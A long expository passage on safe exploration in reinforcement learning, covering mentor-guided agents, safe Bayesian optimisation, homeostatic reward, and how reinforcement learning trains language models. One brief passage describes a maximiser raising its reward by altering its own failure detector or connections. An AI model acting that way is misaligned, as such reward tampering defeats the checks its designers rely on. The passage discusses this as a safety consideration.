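Searching the model for the best plan makes such errors more dangerous. Suppose 100 plans are equally good, and the model's prediction for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the plan with the highest prediction will look about 2.5 units better than it is. With 10,000 plans, it will look about 3.9 units better. A more thorough search is therefore more likely to find a plan that looks best mainly because the model omits one of its dangers.

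The same problem limits training in simulators and laboratories. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives surgery, rescue work and spacecraft control as cases where fatal mistakes during learning are unacceptable and a simulation may not reflect all the intricacies of the physical world. Plaut and colleagues add that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet situations in use that its training did not include. Training in a simulator can still remove many ordinary errors easily, but it cannot reveal a trap that the simulator's builders did not know about.

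### Leaving the exploring to a mentor

An agent can also learn from someone who already knows how to behave safely. The theorem that an asymptotically optimal agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated applies to agents that must eventually try everything. As an alternative, Cohen and colleagues designed an idealised agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a *mentor* act for it. The mentor could be a person or another agent. Mentee works as follows:

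1. It starts with a probability for every environment that a computer program could simulate, and for every policy that the mentor might be following.
2. At each step, it calculates how much information it expects to gain if the mentor takes over for one step, two steps, three steps and so on. It measures this by how much its beliefs about the environment and the mentor would change.
3. It hands control to the mentor with a probability that rises with the expected gain.
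4. If the mentor acts, Mentee revises its beliefs about both the environment and the mentor.
5. If the mentor does not act, Mentee takes the action with the highest expected long-run reward on its present beliefs, and revises only its beliefs about the environment.

The probability of handing over is

β = Σ [1/(*m*²(*m* + 1))] × min(1, η*V*(*m*, *k*)/*m*),

where the sum runs over every length *m* = 1, 2, 3… and every delay *k* from 0 to *m* − 1. *V*(*m*, *k*) is the information that Mentee expected, *k* steps ago, to gain from *m* steps with the mentor in control, and η is a constant that the designer chooses. The fractions add up to 1, so β can never exceed 1. The delays are there so that a lesson can run its course. If a four-step lesson looked worthwhile three steps ago, Mentee still has a reason to hand over the fourth step.

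Cohen and colleagues prove two results about the long run, which hold with probability 1 provided that Mentee looks only a limited distance ahead and that the mentor's true policy is among those it considers:

β → 0 and lim inf (*V*(Mentee) − *V*(mentor)) ≥ 0,

where *V* is again the value of a policy from the present step onwards. Mentee therefore asks for help less and less, and eventually does at least as well as its mentor would.

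The first result holds because Mentee's initial beliefs have finite entropy, so it has only a finite amount to learn. If β kept returning to some fixed level, Mentee would keep having lessons from which it expected a fixed amount of information, and the total would exceed what it had to learn. The second result follows because Mentee, once it can predict what happens under the mentor's policy, can choose that policy whenever it knows of no better one.

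Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee on a grid of 10 by 10 squares. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each square had a 0.2 chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents (Inq, BayesExp and one based on Thompson sampling), which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed over about 6.7 per cent of its steps to the mentor, with a stated uncertainty of 2.5 percentage points.

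The result shows that a learner can surpass a clumsy teacher who knows only what to avoid. The comparison with the other three agents is not a fair test of exploration methods, because they had no mentor and could learn about a trap only by entering it. The programmers, who had placed the traps, supplied the mentor's knowledge. A human mentor would learn what to avoid from training and from other people's mistakes, as a surgeon does.

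Mentee's guarantee is also limited to exploration, which is as safe as the mentor. Cohen and colleagues point out that Mentee could still destroy itself while exploiting, if it generalised badly and mistook a fatal action for a profitable one. A mentor may not be able to prevent this by watching. People avoid many dangerous sequences of actions without recognising the danger, because the sequences are complicated and unfamiliar. A cook who has never mixed two particular cleaning fluids is a safe mentor in this respect, but she may see no reason to object when a robot is about to mix them.

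*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) addresses this weakness with an agent that returns control to a mentor when its uncertainty makes its own plans look risky. The paper proves that the agent's regret relative to its best mentor grows more slowly than the number of steps. It also proves that the agent's own plans will not cause any given low-complexity event (one with a short description) before a mentor has caused it. If no mentor ever mixes the cleaning fluids, the robot will not either. This protection ends once a mentor causes the event. The agent is also still a theoretical ideal, and the paper leaves computable approximations to future work.

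### How often the learner has to ask

Kosoy's method, *delegative reinforcement learning*, gives limits on both the loss and the number of requests for help. The agent considers a finite number of hypotheses, each describing the environment and the habits of an advisor. In every state, the advisor must never take an action that reduces what the agent can achieve in the long run, and must take a best action with a probability greater than some ε. The advisor can be mediocre, since an ε of 1 per cent is allowed.

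The agent divides its time into intervals. At the start of each, it picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to its current probability, and plans to act as if it were true. Before each action, the agent checks whether the advisor would sometimes take that action in the current state under every hypothesis not yet discarded. If so, the action must be safe, because the advisor never enters traps, and the agent takes it. Otherwise the agent delegates the step to the advisor and watches what the advisor does. The agent discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

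Let *h* be roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead. Kosoy proves that the average loss per step shrinks at least as fast as *h*^(−1/4), while the number of delegations grows roughly as *h*^(1/4). If the agent looks ahead 10,000 times as far, the upper bound on its average loss falls to a tenth, and the number of delegations grows about tenfold.

The factor in front of these rates is large. With ten hypotheses, four actions and ε = 0.1, it is at least 75 times an unspecified constant. If that constant is 1, the theorem guarantees an average loss below 0.1 only when the agent looks more than 300 billion steps ahead. Kosoy's result shows that a learner can avoid traps with little help, but an engineer could not use it to determine how much help a particular machine needs.

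Real situations rarely repeat exactly, so an agent also has to judge when an old answer applies to a new case. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*. Let μ(*x*, *a*) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action *a* in situation *x*, and let *m*(*x*) be the mentor's action there. Then for any two situations *x* and *y*,

|μ(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − μ(*x*, *m*(*y*))| ≤ *L* × distance(*x*, *y*).

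For example, if the mentor has advised on an X-ray with a 3-millimetre spot, the same advice should be nearly as safe for an otherwise similar 3.1-millimetre spot.

An example based on the proof in Plaut and colleagues shows that this is not enough by itself. Suppose situations lie on a line of length 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections, and *L* = 1. Each section has its own correct action, which carries no risk, so the mentor, who always takes it, is certain to survive. The risk of the wrong action rises from zero at the edges of a section to 1 in 20,000 in the middle, and averages 1 in 40,000. An agent that lives for a million steps and asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections without an answer. If it guesses wrong in half of them, it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times, and its chance of survival is e^(−11.25), or about 1 in 77,000.

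The agent can do much better if it knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a class with finite *VC dimension*. This is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every combination of two possible answers. If an adversary can choose the situations without restriction, a stricter measure replaces it. The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy and occasionally asks the mentor a question at random to update the weights. It also asks when the present situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the agent is considering. The random questions keep mistakes few, and the questions about unfamiliar situations limit the harm from each one. As the planned number of steps grows, the total added chance of catastrophe shrinks to zero.

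Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to agents that must also earn rewards. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place and lives a separate life, so an agent that falls into a trap gets no credit for doing its best there. Both its total regret and its number of questions grow roughly as

*T*^((2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2)),

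where *T* is the number of steps and *n* the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The proof uses the fact that the agent never sees its rewards. Its behaviour can't depend on which states count as bad, so its guarantee against catastrophe applies to many different definitions of "bad" at once. It must therefore end up in much the same states as the mentor.

The agent becomes independent very slowly. Ignoring constant factors, the share of steps on which it asks for help falls to 1 per cent after 100 million steps if *n* = 1, but only after 10⁴⁴ steps if *n* = 10. The agent also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, and Plaut and colleagues note that recognising unfamiliar situations remains a major open problem. If the risk of cancer rose abruptly above 3 millimetres, an agent that compared spots only by size would wrongly treat the 3.1-millimetre spot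 as familiar.

### Extending what is known to be safe

An agent without a mentor may still know a few actions that are safe, and can try to extend them step by step. In 2015 Yanan Sui and colleagues proposed an algorithm for this called SafeOpt, which aims to allow no failures at all, as the survey *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021) describes. SafeOpt needs at least one safe setting to start from and a limit *L* on how fast the margin of safety can change. It treats a new setting *y* as safe if some safe setting *x* satisfies

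lower estimate of the margin at *x* − *L* × distance(*x*, *y*) ≥ required margin.

It then tests the setting with the most uncertain outcome among the safe settings that might be the best or whose measurement might extend the safe set.

Suppose that a chemical plant makes a product from a mixture of methane and air. More methane gives more product, but mixtures with between about 5 and 15 per cent methane can explode. Above 15 per cent there is too little oxygen. The operators don't know these limits. They know that 1 per cent is safe and that the margin changes by at most 2 points for each percentage point of methane. To keep the example simple, suppose they can measure the margin of any safe mixture exactly, and that in reality it is

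|*x* − 10| − 5

for a mixture with *x* per cent methane. It must not fall below zero.

At 1 per cent the margin is 4, so every mixture up to 1 + 4/2 = 3 per cent is safe. At 3 per cent the margin is 2, which extends the safe range to 4 per cent. The next steps reach 4.5 and 4.75 per cent, each covering half the remaining distance to 5 per cent. After ten steps the operators are within 0.004 points of 5 per cent, but they never get past it. They will therefore never discover that a mixture with 20 per cent methane would also be safe and, if output is proportional to methane, would yield about four times as much as one near 5 per cent.

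Choosing the measurements more cleverly would not help. A second plant could have a margin of 5 − *x*, so that every mixture above 5 per cent explodes. This plant also fits what the operators knew at the start, and it gives the same results as the first up to 5 per cent. A method that never causes an explosion in the second plant can therefore never try 20 per cent in the first. One reliable report that 20 per cent is safe would let the operators reach the rest of the range, because they could then work outwards from there as well.

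The guarantees for these methods allow for this. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) defines the goal as the best setting in the largest safe set that the method can reach from its starting point. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) similarly considers the best result any safe method could hope to achieve from its first safe settings. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) notes that in one dimension the safe set is always an interval that can grow only at its ends. With more dimensions, a method can sometimes go around a dangerous region, but not if the region completely surrounds the safe set.

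The limit *L* also has to be right. If the operators believed the margin changed by at most half a point per percentage point, the first measurement would convince them that everything up to 9 per cent was safe, and they could blow up the plant on their second trial. If they chose a very cautious limit of 10, they would need 36 steps to get within 0.1 points of the boundary, compared with six for a limit of 2. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) notes that the worst-case limit is typically so large that it prevents expansion of the region known to be safe.

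Some later versions do without *L*. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) adapts SafeOpt to tune the controllers of small four-rotor aircraft, and judges safety from a statistical model's range of likely values. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) describes such versions as popular. They are easier to use, but their safety depends on the model's assumptions about how smoothly the aircraft's performance varies, and a crash may be the first sign that those assumptions are wrong.

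*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) lets its agent make some errors. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either follows an existing policy or does nothing, which always earns 0. The policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. It works well in one familiar situation, and its results change by at most *L* per unit of distance from there. The agent follows the policy only in a trusted region within a distance of ln *T* from that situation, where *T* is the number of rounds. In each small cell of the region, it follows the policy until the results show that doing so there is harmful. For a million rounds, the radius is about 14, so following the policy once can lose at most about 14*L*.

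If situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution, the average regret per round tends to zero. But with one-dimensional situations and every constant equal to 1, for about the first 25 million rounds the bound on regret is no better than the most an agent could lose by never acting. Liaw and Plaut also prove that caution sometimes cannot succeed. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, every situation is 1,000 units from the familiar one, and *L* = 1. The policy may earn 1 in every round or lose 999 in every round. An agent that never acts forgoes 1,000 in the first case, and an agent that acts even once loses at least 999 in the second.

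### Small and reversible trials

The operators of the methane plant can also explode the gas in a small, strong tube, which is how chemists found the limits of 5 and 15 per cent. The tube contains the damage, and the trial provides information about the dangerous range that SafeOpt could never have gathered.

However, the test works only if the tube is wide enough. In a tube a millimetre wide, the walls cool the flame so quickly that no mixture of methane and air will burn. Humphry Davy used this effect in his miners' safety lamp of 1815. Anyone who tested the gas in a tube this narrow would wrongly conclude that every mixture is safe. Chemists know to use tubes about 5 centimetres wide because they understand how walls affect flames.

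A small trial can also miss rare effects. If a drug kills 1 patient in 10,000, there is a 74 per cent chance that it will kill no one in a trial of 3,000 patients. If 5 million people then take the drug, it will kill about 500.

With a good theory, people can use small trials to predict a large-scale effect. In a nuclear pile that is too small to sustain a chain reaction, each neutron causes *k* others on average, with *k* below 1, so one neutron leads to 1/(1 − *k*) in total. The total is 2 when *k* = 0.5, 10 when *k* = 0.9 and 100 when *k* = 0.99. Without the formula, a pile with *k* = 0.5 would give little sign of this steep rise. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor in layers and measured the neutrons as it grew. The reciprocal of the total, 1 − *k*, reaches zero when the reaction can sustain itself, so the team could predict roughly how many layers that would take.

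A small trial also has to stay small. In 1859 an English settler in Australia released about two dozen rabbits on his estate for hunting. The rabbits bred and within decades had spread across much of the continent, so recapturing two dozen of them would no longer have reversed the trial.

Some learning agents try to avoid this by taking only actions they can probably undo. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2021 method that uses the order of events to estimate which actions those are. If one state always comes before another in the records, the agent infers that it cannot return from the second to the first. A robot could learn this way that a broken vase does not become whole again, but only if the records include somebody breaking a vase.

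Cohen and colleagues compare safe exploration with bringing up children. For years, parents try to keep their child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that she might break an arm but not her neck. Meanwhile, the child is supposed to learn enough to judge, as an adult, which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate. This works if minor accidents teach her something about serious ones, and if her parents can tell which risks are minor.

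### What the learner has to know beforehand

Plaut and colleagues call the choice between the two unmarked doors the "Heaven or Hell" problem. They and Kosoy conclude that no learner can be sure of avoiding traps without prior knowledge or some other assumption. All these substitutes for a dangerous trial therefore depend on what the learner or its designer already knows. An inherited reflex is reliable only if the relevant part of the world has not changed, and a model is reliable only if it stays accurate beyond its data. Someone has to know that the mentor avoids traps, how quickly safety can change from one setting to the next, or that a small trial resembles the full-scale event.

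This knowledge need not have come from a disaster, since people can explode gas in a tube without harming anyone. But a learner that lacks it can't always get it through its own safe trials. For example, the methane operators can check their limit of 2 points per percentage point as often as they like below 5 per cent, but someone has to test an explosive mixture to find out whether the limit also holds between 5 and 15 per cent.

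## What reinforcement learning shares with this account, and where it differs

The bandit learners, the delivery robot and Mentee all come from *reinforcement learning*, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from a numerical reward. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, its policy gives an action, and the environment returns a reward *r*. The agent's goal is to make

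*J* = E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …]

as large as possible. Here E means the expected value, and γ, the discount factor, is usually a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

The policy is now usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. A basic learning rule changes each parameter θ after an action *a* by

Δθ = η(*r* − *b*) × ∂ ln π(*a*)/∂θ,

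where π(*a*) is the probability the policy gave to that action, *b* is a typical reward and η sets the size of the change. An action that brings more than the typical reward becomes more likely, and one that brings less becomes less likely. Suppose an animal presses a lever with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), starting from θ = 0, which is an even chance. With η = 1 and *b* = 0, one press that earns a reward of 1 raises the probability to 0.62, and a second raises it to 0.71.

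### How the parts correspond

| Ashby's ultrastable system | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Fast loop between organism and environment | Policy that turns observations into actions |
| Switch positions | Policy parameters |
| Essential variables inside or outside their limits | Reward |
| Slow loop that changes the settings | Learning rule that changes the parameters |
| Table of random numbers | Random element in the choice of actions |

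In his article on motor control, Barto draws the same two loops. One runs from a controller to the thing it controls and back. The other passes through a *critic*, which scores the results and sends the score to the controller. In the homeostat, the critic was the relay that closed when a magnet swung too far.

Neither kind of critic has to know the right answer. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, compares such a critic to a film critic who judges a film only by its effect on other people, without having seen it. Similarly, the homeostat's relay responded only to the magnet's position. Barto's long-time collaborator Richard Sutton explains in a Communications of the ACM interview, *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, that the feedback in reinforcement learning evaluates what the agent did but does not specify what it should have done.

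The correspondence is weakest in how the settings change. Unlike the homeostat, the learning rule above changes the parameters even after a success, and usually only a little, so the policy keeps most of what it has learned. It therefore improves gradually, as Thorndike's cats did.

### A line of descent through an opponent

Barto traces the idea of a machine that learns from reward to a 1948 report in which Alan Turing described a "pleasure-pain system". When the machine had no instruction for a situation, it made a random choice and recorded it tentatively. Pain cancelled all the tentative entries and pleasure made them permanent. Ashby finished the homeostat in the same year, but the resemblance between the two designs does not show that either man took the idea from the other.

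In 1954 Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark used a digital computer to simulate a neural network that learned from reward, and Minsky described his own in his doctoral thesis. Research then moved towards learning from examples with known answers, partly because people confused this with learning from reward. Barto quotes Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff, who in 1960 compared their error-correcting method to a boss looking for a better worker "by trial and error". Their method needed the correct output for each example, so it was not trial and error in Thorndike's sense.

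The documents behind the field's revival do mention Ashby, but as someone to disagree with. In *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems*, a report for the United States Air Force, Klopf (1972) cited Ashby's definition of essential variables and disputed his view of what animals aim for. Sutton found Klopf's work at Stanford and wrote to him. Klopf suggested that he apply to the University of Massachusetts, where the Air Force was funding a project to find out whether Klopf's ideas were worth pursuing. The project's final report, *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence* (Barto and Sutton, 1981), described Ashby's homeostat as an example of the view that Klopf rejected.

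These sources show that the founders of modern reinforcement learning knew of Ashby's theory, but not that they built on it. Much of their later mathematics came from dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s as a way to calculate the best policy for a system whose rules are known. In 1989 Chris Watkins fully combined it with learning from experience.

### Staying within limits and seeking a maximum

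Klopf called a system that acts to maximise some quantity a *heterostat*, whereas a homeostat acts to keep its variables steady. He thought that animals are heterostats because their nerve cells are. In his theory, excitation is pleasure for a nerve cell and inhibition is pain, and each cell changes its connections to get more excitation and less inhibition. Animals still work hard to keep their temperature and blood sugar steady, since they cannot maximise anything for long otherwise. But Klopf considered this a subgoal, and he suggested that survival might matter less to living things than people had assumed.

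Klopf reached the idea through an analogy between brains and societies. If a neuron is like a person, and people seek happiness, as Aristotle said, then neurons might seek it too. Klopf admitted that this reasoning was not rigorous and relied on experiments for support. Barto and Sutton defended the more modest point that although evolution favours creatures whose behaviour helps them survive and reproduce, those creatures don't necessarily aim directly at survival.

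A foraging example shows the difference between the two aims without relying on any claim about neurons. Suppose an animal needs 5 units of food a day, and three routes yield 4, 6 and 9. If it tries the routes in random order and stops at the first that keeps it fed, as Ashby's system would, it has an even chance of settling on the route that yields 6. An animal that maximises food keeps looking until it finds the route that yields 9. In the Communications of the ACM interview, Barto recalls Minsky's remark that homeostatic systems are very good at doing nothing. Doing nothing may be sensible for an animal that already has enough food, since it saves effort and avoids danger.

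Maximising reward also allows trade-offs that are ruled out when variables must stay within limits. Suppose a designer gives a robot 1 point for each job it finishes and takes away 10 points for each hour its battery is dangerously hot. If running hot for an hour lets the robot finish 15 extra jobs, it gains 5 points overall. In Ashby's scheme, no number of finished jobs makes up for an essential variable that is out of bounds. The designer can increase the penalty, but still has to choose how many jobs make up for an hour of overheating.

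A reward can still express limits alone. In 1968 Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers described a program called BOXES that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. It received a signal only when the pole fell or the cart reached the end of its track. If failure earns −1 and every other outcome earns 0, a policy that fails after *T* steps has a value of −γ^*T*, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, that is about −0.37 for failure after 100 steps and −0.007 after 500. Every policy that never fails has a value of 0, the maximum. In this task, a maximiser and Ashby's system would therefore accept the same final policies.

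A maximiser can also increase the quantity it maximises in a way that serves no other purpose. Klopf noticed that a neuron could maximise its excitation by setting its excitatory connections to their upper limits and its inhibitory ones to zero, whatever was happening outside it. He excluded this from his model because it could not support learning or survival. Ashby's system has a similar weakness if it can change the device that detects failure, since a relay that never closes would also stop the search.

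Control engineers often want a system that is stable first and then as good as possible. Jiang, Bian and Gao (2020), in *Learning-Based Control*, criticise traditional reinforcement learning because it usually ignores stability. Some of their methods start from a controller that is already known to keep the system stable and improve it in steps. Take a deviation *x* that changes at the rate *x* + *u*, where *u* = −*kx* is the controller's push. The deviation shrinks only if *k* is greater than 1. If the cost is the total of *x*² + *u*² over time, then starting from *x* = 1 it is

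(1 + *k*²)/(2(*k* − 1)).

In this example, the method uses the cost of the present controller as the next value of *k*. If *k* starts at 3, it goes to 2.5 and then 2.417, very close to the best value of about 2.414. If *k* starts at 0.5, the deviation grows without limit and the formula gives a meaningless cost of −1.25, so the next controller would push the wrong way. A version of the method learns from data and doesn't require the system's rules, but it also needs a stable controller at the start.

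### Reward as a return to a set point

Klopf treated maximising and keeping steady as rival aims. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, combine them by defining reward as movement towards a steady state. Let *h*ᵢ be the present value of a variable such as body temperature, and *h*ᵢ* its ideal value, or set point. The animal's *drive* is

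*D*(*H*) = (Σ |*h*ᵢ* − *h*ᵢ|^*n*)^(1/*m*),

where the sum runs over all the variables the body regulates, and *n* and *m* are constants. If an outcome changes the body's state from *H* to *H* + *K*, its reward is

*r* = *D*(*H*) − *D*(*H* + *K*).

With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, the drive from a single variable is the square of its deviation. If an animal is 2 degrees too cold, warming it by 1 degree gives a reward of 4 − 1 = 3. The next degree gives a reward of 1, and a third gives −1 because it makes the animal too warm. The same amount of warming can therefore be a reward or a punishment, depending on the animal's state.

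Other needs also affect the reward. If an animal is 2 units short of food and has no other need, 1 unit of food again gives a reward of 3. If it is also 3 units short of water, the same food reduces the drive only from √(16 + 81) to √(1 + 81), a reward of about 0.8. According to Keramati and Gutkin, this agrees with evidence that an unrelated need makes a reward less attractive.

They prove that maximising these rewards is the same as minimising deviations from the set point, provided that the animal discounts the future. One can see why by adding up the discounted rewards in separate steps:

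Σ γ^*t*(*D*ₜ − *D*ₜ₊₁) = *D*₀ − (1 − γ)(*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + γ²*D*₃ + …).

The starting drive *D*₀ is fixed, so the total reward is greatest when the discounted sum of later drives is smallest. If γ = 1, the intermediate drives cancel, and the total depends only on the first and last drives.

For example, suppose one animal's drive goes from 4 straight to 0, and another's goes from 4 to 8, stays there for a step, and then falls to 0. Without discounting, both receive a total reward of 4. With γ = 0.9, the first still receives 4, but the second receives −4 + 0 + 0.81 × 8 = 2.48. Discounting therefore makes an animal prefer the direct route.

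This result connects reward to set points, but not to Ashby's limits. Suppose the animal dies if its drive passes 5, but the formula doesn't account for death. An animal that stays at 4 earns nothing. Going from 4 to 6 and then to 0 has a calculated value of −2 + 0.9 × 6 = 3.4, so an animal that maximises reward takes this route and dies when its drive passes 5. To prevent this, the model must treat death as the end of all future reward, with a penalty large enough to outweigh any gain.

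Homeostatic reinforcement learning explains how an animal learns to act before anything has gone wrong, which Ashby's rule does not. Alcohol lowers body temperature. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, experimenters injected animals with alcohol every day after the same signal. The animals' temperature dropped markedly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the signal but no alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm themselves in advance. Simulated agents that learned from the drive formula did the same, because warming up early reduced the total deviation.

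Later work extends the theory. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) uses it to explain why the brain's dopamine response to salt depends on whether the animal lacks sodium. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) applies it to long-term diet, and *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (2020) adds an account of how the brain might adjust learned values to the body's needs. These models show that the theory can reproduce a range of behaviour, but they are weaker evidence that brains calculate reward this way, because the constants in the drive formula can be chosen to fit the data.

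### Searching early and giving credit

Ashby's system starts to search only when an essential variable goes out of bounds, whereas exploration rules for bandits test other actions even while the current one is working well. Testing early can be wasteful, but it can also be safer. Suppose an animal has five days of reserves when its food source fails, and each trial of a new source takes two days. It has time for only two trials. If it had tested other sources while it was well fed, it would have missed only a meal or two with each failure.

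Many trained systems do not search in this way once they are in use. Sutton complains in the Communications of the ACM interview that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, "has to learn and then be frozen". A frozen policy still has its fast loop, but its slow loop no longer runs. A language model with frozen weights can try a command, read the error message and try another, but it keeps nothing from these attempts once the record of them is gone.

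Reinforcement learning also involves trying to identify which actions deserve credit for a result. Ashby had concluded that corrections should change only recently active parts, and Klopf's model neuron works on this principle. When it fires, the connections that were active become eligible for change. If excitation follows within a few seconds, the eligible excitatory connections become stronger, and if inhibition follows, the inhibitory ones do. The effect is greatest when the delay is about 0.4 seconds.

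A reward may come long after the actions that led to it. In Sutton's method for such cases, *temporal-difference learning*, the agent learns to predict future reward and treats a change in its prediction as immediate feedback. Suppose an agent passes through room A and then room B, and receives a reward of 1 on leaving B. Each time it leaves a room, it moves that room's predicted reward halfway towards the reward it receives or, if there is none, towards the next room's prediction. Starting from zero, the predictions after one run are 0 for A and 0.5 for B. After two runs they are 0.25 and 0.75, and after three they are 0.5 and 0.875. The agent can then tell, before it receives any reward, that entering A was a good move.

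### What one episode tells a language model

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models to solve problems in mathematics and programming. In a typical episode, the model writes an answer that may run to thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), and a program marks it right or wrong. John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) that such an episode provides a roughly constant number of bits, however long it is. When a model instead learns by copying a worked answer, the information can grow with the number of tokens.

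They tested an implication of this using LoRA, a method that leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If reinforcement learning supplies little information, even a very small addition should have room for it. In their experiments on mathematics problems, training the smallest possible addition worked about as well as training all the weights. They used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, which comes to about 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. The addition had about 3 million parameters, or roughly nine for each bit.

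A pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit of information, and much less when failure is almost certain, as with the lamp on the machine with sixteen settings. If the model succeeds in 1 per cent of its attempts, each result provides only about 0.08 bits on average. Some common training methods lose even more because they compare each attempt with others at the same problem, so the model learns nothing when all the results are the same. At a 1 per cent success rate, every attempt in a group of 32 fails about 72 per cent of the time.

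The success of the small addition supports the estimate but does not prove it, because the useful changes to the model might be simple for another reason. The estimate also counts only the marks, although the problems and any error messages or web pages that the model reads during an episode also affect how the weights change. These methods typically give every token in an answer the same credit, so a sound step in a wrong answer is penalized as much as the mistake. In this respect they are closer to Ashby's slow loop, which evaluates a whole way of behaving at once, than to temporal-difference learning.

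Training also tends to make a model's answers more alike. Ganqu Cui and colleagues measured this in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), using the entropy *H* of the model's choice of the next token. Across several models, performance *R* followed the curve

*R* = −*a*e^*H* + *b*,

where *a* and *b* are constants for each model and task. Performance rose as entropy fell, and most of both changes came early in training. If the curve holds to the end, performance cannot exceed *b* − *a*, the level at which no variety is left. Cui and colleagues slowed the loss by restricting the changes to a small share of tokens that caused most of it.

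This loss matters because trial and error needs variety to select from. If a model always gives the same answer to a problem, another attempt adds no information the learning rule can use.

### Whether training adds abilities or selects them

If an episode provides at most about a bit, reinforcement learning may mainly pick out abilities that a model already has. Yang Yue and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They compared models before and after such training by a measure called *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. For a problem that a model solves with probability *p*,

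pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Suppose the base model (the model before training) solves problem A 30 per cent of the time and problem B 2 per cent of the time. After training, it solves A 90 per cent of the time and never solves B. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model's average success rate is 45 per cent and the base model's is 16 per cent. With 256 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only A.

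Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt at a problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. This held in mathematics, programming and problems with images. In one mathematics test with a model of 32 billion parameters, the base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. The base models were also already fairly likely to write the solutions that the trained models produced. Training on a stronger model's worked answers, by contrast, extended what a model could solve.

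One objection is that a model given many attempts can reach the right answer by guessing. Answers in the American competition AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63 per cent chance of including the right one. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an answer only if another model judged the reasoning behind it to be correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on recent AIME problems even with as many as 1,024 attempts. But guessing probably does not explain all of the original result, because Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand and found valid solutions, and a program that passes a set of tests is hard to write by luck.

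Another objection is that the training was too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles, while trying to keep its outputs varied. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the base model failed to solve however many times it tried. The gains were greatest where the base model had been weakest, but on some mathematics problems the range of what the model could solve shrank. *The Invisible Leash* (2025), by Fang Wu and colleagues, found that training added some solutions but generally removed more.

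Artificial tasks give researchers more control over what a model knows beforehand. Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model made-up operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to train it on combinations of two. The model learned to handle longer combinations it had never practised. Training the model to copy correct answers to the same problems did not have this effect. Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue (2025) found that reinforcement learning added abilities only when the problems were at the edge of what the model could already do.

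Given these results, adding and selecting seem less sharply distinct than the dispute suggests. A base model that solves a problem once in a million attempts has a pass@256 of about 0.03 per cent, so anyone testing it this way would conclude that it cannot solve the problem. Training that raises the rate to one half selects something the model could already produce, but also makes it useful for the first time. The gain comes from eliminating wrong answers, as with Ashby's child who doodles equations. Training reaches its limit when success is so rare that it never occurs. The model is then like the thief at the combination lock, unless easier problems or partial marks first bring success within reach.

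### Exploring outside the laboratory

An agent that acts in the world may do damage while it learns, unlike one that only answers mathematics problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave an early and influential statement of this problem. Its example is a cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but must never put a wet mop in an electrical socket. The paper points out that common exploration rules, such as random choice and optimism about untried actions, are not designed to avoid danger. Exploration that follows a consistent plan could do more harm than random actions, because the agent can carry out a bad plan in full.

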